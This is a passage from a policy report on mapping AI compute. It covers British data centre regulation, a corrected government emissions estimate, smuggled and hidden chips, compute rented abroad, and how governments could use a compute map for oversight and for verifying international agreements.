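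The Loughton site shows how quickly a map entry can become outdated. Legal 500's *Power For A Promise* (2026) reports that Microsoft pulled out in October 2026, reportedly after the local network operator warned that adequate power might not arrive until the early to mid-2030s. A map that recorded the site as future Microsoft capacity would have listed the wrong tenant and probably the wrong date.

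Forecasts of a national shortage depend on similar assumptions. The annex's "compute gap" of up to 5 GW in 2030 is the difference between the highest demand forecast (8.5 GW) and a supply of 3.3 GW. McKinsey thought demand of 6.3 GW more likely, which would reduce the gap to 3 GW. If supply also reached 5.3 GW, as the annex's chart shows for the middle scenario, the gap would be 1 GW.

A map of the compute in Britain also misses most of what Google DeepMind uses, since most of that hardware must be abroad. Epoch AI's median estimate for the company was 1.58 million H100e in December 2025. At the 840 H100e per megawatt of Google's Omaha site, that much compute would need about 1.9 GW of IT power, more than all British data centres had in 2024. Even the low end of Epoch AI's interval would need 1.2 GW, over twice Britain's estimated AI capacity.

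### From the Future of Compute Review to the Roadmap

British policy on compute focused first on supply. In 2022 the government commissioned the Future of Compute Review, which an independent panel completed in 2023, to assess whether the country had enough computing for research and the economy. Jess Whittlestone, Shahar Avin, Lennart Heim, Markus Anderljung and Girish Sastry responded that the review had overlooked governance. They called for developers to report very large training runs and for compute providers to check their customers.

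Each proposal would fill a different gap in a map. Suppose a British company rented 30,000 H100s in Texas to train a model. A survey of British data centres would miss the project, but requiring developers to report large training runs could reveal it. If a foreign company rented a cluster in Wales, the provider's customer check could identify who controlled that company. The US executive order of October 2023 included versions of both ideas, though neither lasted.

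The 2025 Roadmap was again mainly about providing compute. Its ten actions deal with public machines, allocation, Growth Zones, energy and support for British chip companies. It does not require developers to report training runs or providers to check customers. It says Britain will work with allies to shape the governance of AI compute, but makes no specific proposal.

The computing capacity reserved for the AI Security Institute contributes most directly to oversight. The institute can use it to test models and study severe risks without buying computing time from the companies it examines. This helps once the institute has access to a model, but it doesn't show who is training one.

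The Roadmap treats sovereignty largely as a matter of location. It calls for capacity that is "physically located in the UK" and aligned with national goals, while the UK continues to rely on foreign suppliers. The annex acknowledges that a data centre built in Britain could still allow foreign access to sensitive information.

### Data centres' duties

The nearest thing to a register comes from the UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025), which would make large data centres essential services, a category that already includes energy, transport, water and health. According to Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*, the duties would start at 1 MW of rated IT load, or 10 MW for a data centre that serves only its owner's business. They would apply to foreign operators that provide the service in Britain, and Ofcom, the communications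 regulator, would oversee the duties. The bill was at Report Stage in the House of Lords in September 2026, according to Mondaq's *Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*.

The threshold is based on electrical power. Foot Anstey's *Cyber Security & Resilience Bill* explains that rated IT load means the maximum power available to the computing equipment, whatever that equipment is. To supervise the sector, Ofcom would need to know which operators are above the threshold, but it could find this out without asking about accelerators or tenants.

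Operators would have to report incidents that significantly affect their systems or the continuity of their service. According to a UK government factsheet, they would also have to report incidents that *could* have had such an effect, so Ofcom would learn of near misses too. They would not have to report an ordinary training run, however large.

Because the threshold is higher for companies' own sites, a data centre just below 10 MW would fall outside the duties if it served only an AI developer's own business. It could still hold about 7,800 H100s, enough for a training run of 10^25 FLOP in under six weeks. An amendment proposed by Baroness Kidron, in the UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026), would cover smaller data centres if Ofcom thought an incident there would seriously affect the economy or society. A small site that supports hospitals would meet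 that test more readily than one that trains models.

The bill also regulates cloud services, which creates an overlap when a cloud company runs its own data centre. Microsoft wants Parliament to exclude data centres that only support another regulated service, so that companies don't face two sets of duties for the same operation. The exclusion is reasonable for cyber security, since the cloud service would remain regulated. But it would make Ofcom's list of data centres less useful for mapping, because the list would omit some of the buildings most likely to hold AI compute.

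Some peers have tried to use the bill for AI oversight. Mondaq's *Digital Explainer* reports that Lord Tarassenko proposed three amendments connected with statutory powers for the AI Security Institute. Lord Clement-Jones proposed a "kill switch" that would let the state intervene if an AI model malfunctioned or someone turned it into a weapon. The government resisted this proposal. DSIT, the department behind both the Roadmap and the original bill, no longer exists, and the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport has taken over the bill.

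The newest measure gives companies an incentive to share information. On 28 October 2026, the new Burnham government published a Data Centre Covenant, under which "strategic" data centres can receive help with grid connections if they pass five tests. The security test includes sharing information with the government and the National Cyber Security Centre. Developers need power most, so ministers have considerable bargaining strength and could ask each applicant to list its chips and main tenants. However, the Covenant binds only projects that want the help, and according to Legal 500, the government has yet to settle the definition of "strategic".

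### The correction of the evidence annex

In the original July 2025 version of the annex, DSIT estimated that AI compute would produce 0.025 to 0.142 million tonnes of carbon dioxide (MtCO₂) "by 2035". It compared this with the annual emissions of 5,000 to 23,600 households. In the April 2026 version, it estimated 34 to 123 MtCO₂ over the ten years from 2025 to 2035, or 0.9 to 3.4 per cent of projected national emissions.

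The household comparison treats the first range as emissions in a single year, while the second is a ten-year total. The new range averages 3.4–12.3 MtCO₂ a year, roughly 90 to 140 times the old one. Computer Weekly and *UK quietly increases AI emissions forecast 100-fold* (Bambridge, 2026) both described the increase as about a hundredfold, which is fair for annual emissions. Dividing the new totals by the old figures gives about 900 to 1,400, but that compares ten years of emissions with one.

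Gabbatiss exposed the problem in March 2026 with a simple check. The highest scenario had 11.2 GW of AI computing in 2035. Running at 90 per cent of capacity, it would use about 88 terawatt-hours of electricity a year:

0.142 million tonnes ÷ 88 terawatt-hours ≈ 1.6 grams of CO₂ per kilowatt-hour

The government's target for the grid in 2030 was 50 grams. The original estimate therefore assumed, in effect, that data centres would run on almost carbon-free electricity, even in its pessimistic scenario. DSIT declined to explain the analysis to Gabbatiss, then removed it and published new figures the following month.

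The most likely explanation is a unit error. The original chart of emissions from 2025 to 2035 has an axis in thousands of tonnes that runs up to 160,000, or 160 million tonnes. If the highest bar stood for 142,000 thousand tonnes, the correct figure was 142 MtCO₂. Misreading it as 142,000 tonnes would give 0.142 MtCO₂. Restoring the missing factor of 1,000 gives a range of 25–142 MtCO₂, close to the new one. The text also seems to present the ten-year total as annual emissions.

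The government has not confirmed this. DSIT's *Compute Evidence Annex* (2026) lists the changes but attributes them only to "new analysis". The scenarios also changed, so correcting the units would not fully explain the new range. Its yearly average is at least plausible compared with outside work. Gabbatiss calculates that the 11.2 GW in the highest scenario would emit about 2 MtCO₂ a year if gas supplied 5 per cent of the electricity, and more than 30 MtCO₂ if data centres relied heavily on gas.

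The corrected annex still contains doubtful figures. It projects that AI compute in Britain will consume 0.1 to 0.5 trillion cubic metres of water in 2035. The original version put global water withdrawal for AI at 4.2 to 6.6 billion cubic metres by 2027. The British figure would be at least 15 times the global one, so another mistake with units seems likely. The corrected annex also cites a chart of cumulative use to support a figure it describes as annual.

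The annex also makes an error about the cost of AI training. It estimates that training GPT-4 in Britain would cost about £9.5 billion, assuming this needs a 1 GW data centre, but elsewhere it puts the power needed to train such a model at 10 to 100 MW. At the same cost per watt, the total would be £95 million to £950 million.

A register of data centres would not have prevented the emissions mistake, which a simple arithmetic check could have caught. But the mistake shows how much official knowledge of British compute depends on models. McKinsey estimated demand, DSIT used that estimate to work out the chips and electricity required, and another model estimated the resulting emissions. Officials had no measured total for AI sites to check the result against. Even the corrected range is wide, largely because nobody knows how much AI compute Britain will have or how clean its electricity will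 be. In June 2026, the energy minister Michael Shanks called growth in data centres' demand "inherently uncertain" in a parliamentary answer recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Carbon Emissions* (2026).

### What a British map can record

The table shows what a British map could contain at the end of 2026. The middle column includes information that authorities would get only if the cyber security bill becomes law or a company seeks help under the Covenant.

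| Field | Known publicly | Known to some authority | Unknown to the public and probably to government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Public machines and many large private sites | Planning authorities and electricity networks know of new sites and large connections | Which of the 330 or so data centres hold large AI clusters |
| Power | National estimate of 1.8 GW of IT power in 2024; plans for some sites | Networks know connection sizes; Ofgem knows the pipeline; Ofcom could obtain rated IT load under the bill | How much power goes to accelerators |
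| Building owner and operator | Usually, for large sites | Ofcom could identify operators above the threshold | Ultimate control, where company structures are complex |
| Owner of the chips | Public machines; some hyperscaler sites | Government could ask applicants under the Covenant | Most machines in colocation halls |
| Number and type of chips | Approximate total for the AIRR | Government, for its own machines | Most private fleets |
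| Network between chips | Some details of public machines | Government, for its own machines | Which private chips could work on one training run |
| Tenants and users | Occasional company announcements | Government, for AIRR projects | Most private tenants and their parent companies |
| Training or inference | Broad forecasts | Government, for AIRR allocations | The division at nearly every private site |
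| Compute that British developers use abroad | Outside estimates for Google DeepMind | No general British reporting duty | The location and purpose of most of it |

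## Compute that a map misses

The last premise in the case for mapping compute is that governments can find the sites and identify the parties. The British example suggests that they can find most large buildings but identify very few tenants. A map can miss compute that is hidden from the authorities, scattered over many places, rented in another country, or newer than the last report. Hidden compute gets the most attention, but the other gaps can be just as large and usually arise without anyone breaking a rule.

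### Smuggled chips

The most closely studied kind of hidden compute is American-designed chips smuggled into China in breach of US export controls. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that these came to 660,000 H100e by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure is about 3 per cent of the world's stock and a third of China's.

Epoch AI made the estimate in two ways, because every smuggled chip has to leave a legitimate seller and then reach a buyer. For the first, it added up the cases in indictments and press investigations from 2024 and 2025, which came to nearly 300,000 H100e. It lowered this total to account for false allegations and chips that never reached China, then raised it to account for undiscovered smuggling, which gave a median of 530,000 H100e.

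The estimate of smuggled compute depends mainly on what share of smuggling is detected. Epoch AI's central guess is about 25 per cent, partly because that is the detection rate for tax evasion. It gives the range as 10 to 80 per cent in the main text and 10 to 60 per cent in a note. If 200,000 of the alleged H100e arrived, a detection rate of 80 per cent would imply a total of 250,000, and a rate of 10 per cent would imply 2 million.

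Two cases also account for nearly nine-tenths of the alleged total. In one, American prosecutors accuse employees of Supermicro, a server maker, of diverting $2.5 billion worth of chips, though the indictment explicitly places only $510 million worth of servers in China. In the other, Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Courts have yet to test most of the allegations, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of Megaspeed's missing chips went to China.

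Epoch AI's second method is based on the market inside China, where selling these chips is legal. It multiplies the number of vendors by the number of chips each one sells, then adds an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports. For 2024, Epoch AI assumed between 38 and 150 vendors, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. The median estimate for the two years was 700,000 H100e, with an interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million. For its final estimate, Epoch AI combined the results of both methods, giving more weight to the first.

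Other estimates are similar. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, put the number for 2024 at 140,000 chips, and Epoch AI put it at 169,000. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 H100e for 2024 and 2025 together. But the three estimates are not independent, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI borrowed several of CNAS's assumptions about vendors. The underlying market data are thin. CNAS (2025) found 132 listings on three Chinese marketplaces, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024, and called the data patchy and probably unreliable.

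Trade statistics provide a more independent check. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China. If all of the $3.2 billion difference were spent on AI servers, it would buy about 180,000 H100e at the prices in the Supermicro case. Malaysia is only one route, so this figure is consistent with a total of several hundred thousand H100e across all routes.

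C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, has used Chinese government records and trade data to identify ways that restricted Nvidia chips probably reach users in China, including universities. Given these findings and the indictments, it is no longer tenable to say there is "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", as Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, did in 2025 (quoted in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*).

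Smuggling distorts the maps of both the country that accelerators leave and the country they enter. If Malaysia counted accelerators by adding up import permits, its total would be too high because it would include any that had since left. Foreign governments would underestimate China's stock, but the Chinese government might not, because it could ask data centres what they had installed.

It is also hard to tell from the total whether anyone has assembled a large cluster from these chips. One vendor told the New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 at a time, while Erich Grunewald, a co-author of the CNAS paper, told Transformer that some shipments contain 10,000. The median estimate is about 20 times the 32,500 chips needed for a training run of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, but the chips are spread among many buyers.

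### Secret sites

Hidden clusters matter more for oversight than hidden individual chips, and larger clusters are harder to hide. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) assessed detection methods at different cluster sizes and concluded that satellite images can reliably reveal a site of 10,000 H100e, which draws about 10 MW, because its cooling equipment is unusual for a building of that size. Below that level, sites increasingly resemble ordinary commercial buildings, and there are far more buildings to check.

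This assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten think that secret clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e can't be ruled out, although hiding 100,000 would be difficult. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that 100,000 H100s would draw about 130 MW. A cluster of 10,000 H100e is too small for a quick frontier training run, but one of 100,000 could complete a 10^26 FLOP run in about a month.

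Koopmanschap and Barten also give a rough upper limit on the size of a secret cluster. Epoch AI linked 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million H100e to particular companies. It assigned about 1.1 million of the remaining 4.5 million to China as a whole and the rest to small or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that researchers could trace much of this too, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for. The true maximum is probably far lower, since this limit assumes that every untraced chip is in the same place. However, a chip with a known owner can still be at an unknown site.

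None of this gives a probability of detection, and the evidence for the 10,000 figure is weak. Koopmanschap and Barten took it from a single open-source analysis, and they acknowledge that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, from the Federation of American Scientists, says there was no public baseline assessment of what satellite images can and cannot show about data centres.

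The limit also changes as hardware improves. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives a growth rate of 1.6 times per year for the work chips do per watt. At that rate, a 10 MW site that holds 10,000 H100e today could hold about 41,000 in three years without becoming easier to find.

The nearest thing to a published probability is an estimate by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that has described a possible US-China agreement to control AI chips. The group estimated how much compute China could divert without the United States getting unambiguous evidence, if China began a competent effort a year before the agreement and the United States enforced the terms well. Its 80 per cent interval, quoted in a comment on *Additional research for Plan A*, is 0.1 to 1.4 per cent of the world's AI compute. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) reports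 the result as an ability to track down 98.5 per cent of existing chips, which leaves 1.5 per cent untracked, close to the pessimistic end of that interval.

The world had roughly 34 million H100e in late 2026, so the interval corresponds to between 34,000 and 480,000 H100e. Even the low end is enough for a 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP. The estimate depends on inspectors and customer records that no government has today, so a map made today would probably miss more. According to the post, team members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain.

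Governments could supplement satellites with other ways of finding sites. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists inspections, whistleblowers and the records of companies that supply data centres with specialised equipment. If three independent methods each had a 50% chance of finding a site, at least one would succeed seven times out of eight. But some methods depend on the same clues. Satellite images and electricity data, for example, both depend on a site's heavy power use, so combining them adds less than this calculation suggests.

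The US government knows about some AI compute that is secret from the public, and a civilian regulator might not know about it either. *U.S. Spy Agencies Experience $9 Billion AI Chip Reality Check* reports that the Trump administration approved a request for $9 billion to buy advanced AI chips, mainly for the CIA and the National Security Agency. Epoch AI also puts the capital cost of Google's Omaha site, which has 199,000 H100e, at $9 billion, so the agencies' money could pay for roughly 200,000 H100e at a similar price. The Next Web's *The AI cloud is heading into the vault* (2026) reports that CoreWeave is bringing its cloud platform into secure data centres for American intelligence and defence agencies.

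The evidence on China is less direct. Strider and SCSP's *China AI Infrastructure Surge Report* (2025) counted 856 organisations involved in building the country's AI data centres and found that at least 88, or about 10 per cent, had ties to the armed forces, the defence industry or organisations under US sanctions. Strider is a commercial intelligence company, and its count covers organisations rather than chips. A supplier with a military customer may also build ordinary data centres, so the 10 per cent isn't an estimate of China's military compute.

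### Training spread over several sites

A developer can split a training run between distant sites. Whether a map misses these sites depends on their size. A company that links its own campuses still has large campuses, each with a substation, cooling equipment and an owner. If it split a run of 10^26 FLOP equally between four of them, each would need about 8,100 H100s and draw about 11 MW. All four would exceed the thresholds in the Finnish, European and proposed federal rules.

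A government could still misread such a map by judging four medium-sized clusters separately and missing that together they could train a frontier model quickly. To avoid this, it needs to record which sites share a user and work together, as the US remote-access rule does by adding up "linked data centers".

Google trained the largest version of its first Gemini model across several data centres in 2023, and said its network was fast enough to keep all the chips working in step. The training took about 5 × 10^25 FLOP by outside estimates, a tenth of Grok 4's total. Companies publish few details of this kind, so larger runs across several sites may well have followed without being reported.

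Owners of small machines can also pool them over the internet. In 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on a trillion tokens (words and word fragments), using machines from about 30 contributors on three continents. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, this took 6 × 10^22 FLOP, about 8,000 times less than Grok 4. Prime Intellect reported that the chips spent 83 to 96 per cent of their time computing and the rest waiting for data from other sites. They waited longest when the machines were on different continents.

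That run was efficient, and the main obstacle to a larger one was the number of chips. INTELLECT-1 used at most 112 H100s at once, and those chips would need about 70 years to perform 10^26 FLOP. To finish in 90 days, the organizers would have to find about 4,000 eight-chip servers and keep them working together. A map of large sites would not show such a run, because each server could be in a different building and draw only about 10 kilowatts.

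Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* argues that decentralized training is unlikely to hide frontier-scale compute from governments soon. So few companies own large numbers of chips that a government could track their purchases, even if they spread the chips across many sites. Cloud companies that shared customer records could also notice a customer splitting a training run among them. The argument is convincing for new accelerators from the main suppliers. It is weaker for chips that have had several owners, and the record sharing is only a proposal.

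*Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that scattered training undermines detection methods that look for large sites, but that whistleblower programmes and records of who has owned each chip could still work. So as training becomes easier to scatter, a government gains more from recording chip sales than from searching for buildings.

### Compute rented in another country

A complete national map can still show nothing about the country's leading developer. Suppose a Brazilian company rents 32,500 H100s in Norway for three months. Brazil's customs service would record no imported chips, its grid operator would record no extra load, and a list of Brazilian-owned chips would omit the rented ones. The clearest trace in Brazil might be a payment to a foreign company, which would be $105 million to $210 million at the rental prices used earlier.

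Norway could find the cluster but might not learn that the user was Brazilian. Brazil would therefore need to get that information from the developer, the cloud provider or the Norwegian government. For a country with little compute of its own, the compute its map misses abroad could easily exceed any hidden within its borders.

*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about 9 million H100e are commercially available to rent. It starts with the roughly 20 million H100e that American suppliers sold from 2022 to 2025. Subtracting sales to China and to companies without a cloud business leaves about 16 million, and the paper then makes further deductions, including the compute set aside for American frontier developers. The result is nearly 14 times Epoch AI's central estimate for smuggling, but it includes everything that customers from all countries could rent,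 so it doesn't show how much Chinese companies actually rent.

USCC, a commission that advises Congress, warned in *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024) that cloud computing increased the danger of advanced compute abroad "leaking" into China. Epoch AI's smuggling figures, published in April 2026 when renting was still generally legal, leave out rented compute. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government can't know how China uses compute without something like customer checks. The remote-access rule of November 2026 now requires such checks, but mainly to find customers from restricted countries, so Brazil would not learn about its own developer from them.

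Even in the host country, a colocation landlord may be several contracts away from the final user. It might lease a hall to a cloud provider, which sells capacity to a reseller, which serves a start-up with a parent company elsewhere. To identify the parent, an official would have to ask the cloud provider, the reseller and the start-up in turn, possibly in three countries, and any of them might refuse, citing confidentiality.

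The name on a data centre is also a poor guide to who uses it. Shah and Feldman (2026), in *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies*, point out that American and Chinese companies lease space in the same data centres. They are concerned about espionage, but this sharing also means that a map giving each site a single nationality would often be wrong.

The difficulty extends beyond rented space. Epoch AI lists Google as the owner of the chips at Google's Omaha site, one of the best-documented data centres in the world, but marks Google DeepMind as only a "speculative" user.

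### Chips newer than the record

A map also becomes incomplete even when nobody hides or moves anything, because companies keep installing more chips. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If this continues, the total stock will grow at about the same rate. The table shows how quickly a perfect record would go out of date if the stock grew 2.6-fold a year, as it did up to mid-2026.

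| Time since the last report | Share of the present stock on the record |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 92% |
| 3 months | 79% |
| 6 months | 62% |
| 1 year | 38% |

At this rate, a register that was complete on 1 January would cover less than 95 per cent of the stock by 21 January. Compute in a single country grows less steadily than this. A small country might add almost nothing for two years and then double its compute when one cluster starts up, so an annual survey could be nearly right for a long time and then miss about half of the country's compute.

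A record in megawatts would miss much of the expected growth in compute at the Omaha site. Epoch AI projects that the site's compute will grow 4.5-fold by the third quarter of 2028, to 904,000 H100e, while its IT power will rise by only two-thirds, to 395 MW.

A new tenant may leave no physical trace, as when Anthropic rented Colossus 1. The Finnish bill's duty to report a new owner or operator would not cover a change of tenant, so even frequent updates would miss it.

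Old data can also make a total too high. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records that in April 2026 Epoch corrected stale figures for Oracle's Nvidia chips, which it had failed to subtract from other owners' holdings. The mistake had added about a million H100e, or 5 per cent, to the world total.

### What 95 per cent coverage leaves out

A register that covered 95 per cent of a country's AI chips would be far better than any that exists. Whether that is good enough depends on the size of the country's stock. For a 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP, which needs about 32,500 H100s, the comparison is:

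missing chips = 5% × national stock

coverage needed = 1 − 32,500 ÷ national stock

The second formula gives the coverage at which the missing chips would be just enough for one run. The US figure in the table is 70 per cent of 34 million H100e, slightly below the share of almost three-quarters that Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment, report for May 2025. The British figure is the number of H100s that the country's estimated 0.5 GW of AI capacity could power, and the last row is hypothetical.

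| Country | National stock (H100e) | Missing 5% (H100e) | Runs of 10^26 FLOP possible at once | Coverage needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 24 million | 1.2 million | 37 | 99.9% |
| United Kingdom | 390,000 | 19,500 | None in 90 days; one in 150 days | 91.7% |
| Small country | 20,000 | 1,000 | None in 90 days; one in eight years | None |

In the small country, even the entire stock could not complete the run in 90 days, so a government worried only about runs of this size would not need a register. In the United States, the missing 5 per cent would be enough for 37 simultaneous runs. The 98.5 per cent coverage in the AI Futures Project's plan would still leave 360,000 H100e unmapped, enough for 11 runs. The 95 per cent standard becomes inadequate once a national stock reaches 650,000 H100e, because the missing chips could then complete one run.

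These comparisons describe the worst case, in which one developer controls all the missing chips and can make them work together. If the American register left out only sites below 1 MW, the missing 1.2 million H100e would be spread over at least 1,500 sites with no more than about 780 H100s each. A developer would struggle to assemble 32,500 chips from them. If the register instead exempted a single site the size of Colossus 2, nearly all the missing compute would be in one place. A government should therefore look at which sites its rules leave out before it worries about the percentage of compute missing.

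It also has to know the true total to calculate a percentage. Operators' reports can't supply this, since they add up only to what operators have declared. An error like the one Epoch AI corrected would be as large as the missing 5 per cent. Customs data provide a separate total, and in October 2026 Epoch AI introduced an explorer that uses them to estimate each country's share of AI compute. But customs data also have gaps, as the $3.2 billion difference between the Chinese and Malaysian figures shows.

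## What a government can do with a compute map

A compute map is worth compiling only if officials can make better decisions with it. Sastry and colleagues group these decisions under three functions: visibility (finding out who develops and uses advanced AI), allocation (changing who gets compute, for which projects and how soon) and enforcement (preventing breaches of rules and responding to them). They present the policies listed under each function as ideas to explore, and disagree among themselves about which would be desirable.

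Visibility depends most on a map, while some of the other ideas hardly need one. For example, governments could set up a "compute reserve" to buy most new advanced chips at market prices and release them quickly or slowly, much as a central bank manages the money supply. They would buy from a handful of chip makers, regardless of where the data centres were. Manufacturers could also build limits into the chips, such as a licence that expires unless a regulator renews it. Such limits are unproven and would exist only in new chips, so regulators would still need a map to find the older ones.

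### Five uses and the fields they need

| Use | Function | Fields the map needs | What officials still have to find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing which companies to ask about training runs | Visibility | Number and type of chips, network speed, links between sites, main users and their parent companies | Whether the company is training a model, and what kind |
| Placing customer checks on the right providers | Visibility and enforcement | Companies that rent out computing time, their resellers, their home countries and the capacity they offer | Who the customers are, and what each rents from other providers |
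| Reaching a site quickly in an incident | Enforcement | Address, operator, round-the-clock contact, current tenants, other services in the building | Which machines run the model, and whether copies exist elsewhere |
| Directing public compute to researchers | Allocation | Capacity open to domestic users, chip type, price, waiting time, idle hours | Which projects deserve support and have the staff to use it |
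| Checking an international agreement | Visibility and enforcement | Chip inventory with serial numbers, record of transfers, building plans, network links, power supply | Whether the inventory is complete and what the chips are doing |

Officials have to sort the map by user rather than by site to decide which companies to question. Suppose they want to hear from anyone who could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, which takes about 32,500 H100s. One site has 60,000 H100s, rented to 200 customers, the largest of which has 5,000. A second has 40,000, all used by one developer. Two more have 20,000 each, joined by a fast link and rented to a single company. Sorting by user would identify the developer and the company renting the linked pair. Officials who sorted by site would pick out the first two sites and miss that company.

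The chip counts can be rough at this stage, because mistakes do little harm. A company that gets a letter in error can reply that it uses its chips to select advertisements. If the counts may be wrong by a factor of 1.5, officials can write to every user with more than about 20,000 H100s.

The company that sells the computing time should check customers, since a colocation landlord has no account for the final user. According to Sastry and colleagues, a provider can identify its large customers from chip-hours, chip types and network connections without looking at their data. If checks are required only for direct buyers of very large amounts of compute, they will hardly affect consumers. A government with a full list of providers can also ask all of them about the same customer to find out whether it has split its order among them.

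Officials need to act fast in an incident. Sastry and colleagues suggest that if investigators can trace harmful outputs to a particular model, regulators could work with the compute provider to shut the model down and identify who deployed it. Authorities already close illegal websites with anonymous owners by going through the hosting company. The most useful entry on the map may be the phone number of an engineer who can stop one customer's jobs, because cutting power to the whole building could also shut down other customers' systems, such as a hospital's.

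Shutting down one site may not stop a dangerous model, because someone who has the model's weights can start another copy with a few dozen chips elsewhere. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* (2026) reports that after Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres in the Gulf in March 2026, most customers resumed work in other regions from backups or copies. The user of a dangerous model could do the same after a government shut down the site.

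Governments need different information to direct public compute to researchers. Universities and non-profits struggle to outbid companies for chips, and a map can help a government find out why. If domestic clouds have idle accelerators, grants to rent them could help quickly. If every suitable cluster is full, grants would mostly push up prices, and the government would have to add capacity or rent abroad. Sastry and colleagues suggest prioritising work that reduces risks, such as cyber defence. They add that subsidised compute needs skilled users, and that it needs oversight because public money can fund dangerous research.

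A compute map is hardest to rely on in an international agreement, because a government that planned to cheat would be reporting its own compute. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes that inspectors first exclude compute that could not support a large training run, then verify that nobody is using the rest for one. Large training runs serve as a proxy for dangerous AI, which nobody yet understands well enough to ban directly.

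*Verifying International Agreements on AI* borrows another practice from the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks nuclear plants against their designs. Inspectors could check data centres the same way, to make sure they have no hidden rooms for undeclared clusters. Sastry and colleagues also suggest an international registry in which chip makers, sellers and resellers would record every transfer. However, inspectors can't detect AI chips by their radiation, as they can with uranium.

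Barnett and Scher want the world to be able to halt frontier AI development, but they list as an open question which compute governments would have to monitor after a halt began. Rival governments could still benefit from exchanging imperfect maps. During the Cold War, American politicians overestimated the number of Soviet missiles and pressed for more American ones. Sastry and colleagues warn that large investments in compute could cause similar fears if nobody explains what the compute is for.

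### From "could train" to "is training"

The fields in the table help officials identify who could train a frontier model. To learn whether anyone is doing so, officials need evidence of how the chips are used, which they can get from developers' reports, providers' records or inspections.

The simplest source is reports from developers, like those the 2023 US order called for. A dishonest developer may file nothing, but officials can compare the reports with the map to see which large users have not filed. The main drawback is the risk to trade secrets. A competitor that learned how much compute a model took could estimate the cost of matching it. Sastry and colleagues expect an agency that holds every developer's plans to be an attractive target for spies, and an agency employee who left for a rival company could take valuable knowledge with them.

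Providers' usage records give officials evidence that doesn't depend on the developer's honesty. At 40 per cent utilisation, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 70 million H100-hours:

32,500 chips × 90 days × 24 hours ≈ 70 million chip-hours

Billing records can rule out such a run more reliably than they can confirm one. A customer billed for 5 million H100-hours can't have completed one with that provider, while a customer billed for 80 million might have, or might have used the time for experiments or serving users. Sharing the records would intrude little on privacy because providers already keep them for billing, though they do show how much a company spends on compute. Developers that use their own chips, such as Google and Meta, may have no such bills, so officials would have to ask for internal records.

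A cluster's activity can also suggest whether it is being used for training or inference. Inference for customers needs constant internet traffic, while training mostly uses data stored on site. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* adds that power draw may help distinguish the two. Reinforcement learning makes this harder, because much of it looks like inference.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes collecting evidence at the link between a data centre and the outside world, rather than inside each accelerator. Inspectors would get raw evidence of how an operator uses the compute, but would still have to check that the operator's account is correct and that the work is allowed. The same link carries customers' questions and the model's answers, so a badly designed scheme could expose far more than regulators need.

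Inspectors can learn the most by reading a developer's code, logs and plans, but this also puts the most trade secrets at risk. Proposed remedies include chips that keep secure logs, which developers can later show to inspectors, and software that reports only whether the work complied with the rules. Sastry and colleagues consider these methods promising but immature, and warn that crude monitoring of workloads could be disastrous for privacy. A regulator should therefore start with billing records and inspect only the few large users whose compliance it can't confirm from them.

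### Security, burden and power

Critics can object that an attacker could use a detailed map as a target list. In October 2026 Ukrainian drones struck three data centres belonging to Yandex, Russia's largest internet company. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, the sites house Yandex's three supercomputers, which run on Nvidia A100s that Russia can't easily replace. Barnett and Scher describe a possible future in which rival countries hold back each other's AI projects by threatening to sabotage them. A map of a rival's clusters would be very useful to a government making such threats.

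Keeping addresses secret would give little protection, however. Data centres are large, fixed and usually above ground, and the article cites Yandex's own blog for the supercomputers' location. But this doesn't justify publishing everything, because a record of each hall's chips, power supply and backup sites would still save an attacker a lot of work.

Another objection is that reporting burdens small operators. Sastry and colleagues would exclude small-scale computing partly for this reason. They estimate that AI chips for data centres made up less than 1 per cent of all high-end chips in 2022, so rules for large clusters would leave nearly all computing unaffected. They concede that a threshold set high today could later cover a sizeable part of the industry, and recommend reviewing it at least once a year.

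A higher threshold can also exempt dangerous models, so governments could instead ask small operators for less information. The proposed US energy survey would take an estimated 8.7 hours a year, which most companies with 1 MW of equipment could manage. Identifying every tenant's ultimate owner takes much more work, so a government could require it only of providers with thousands of accelerators.

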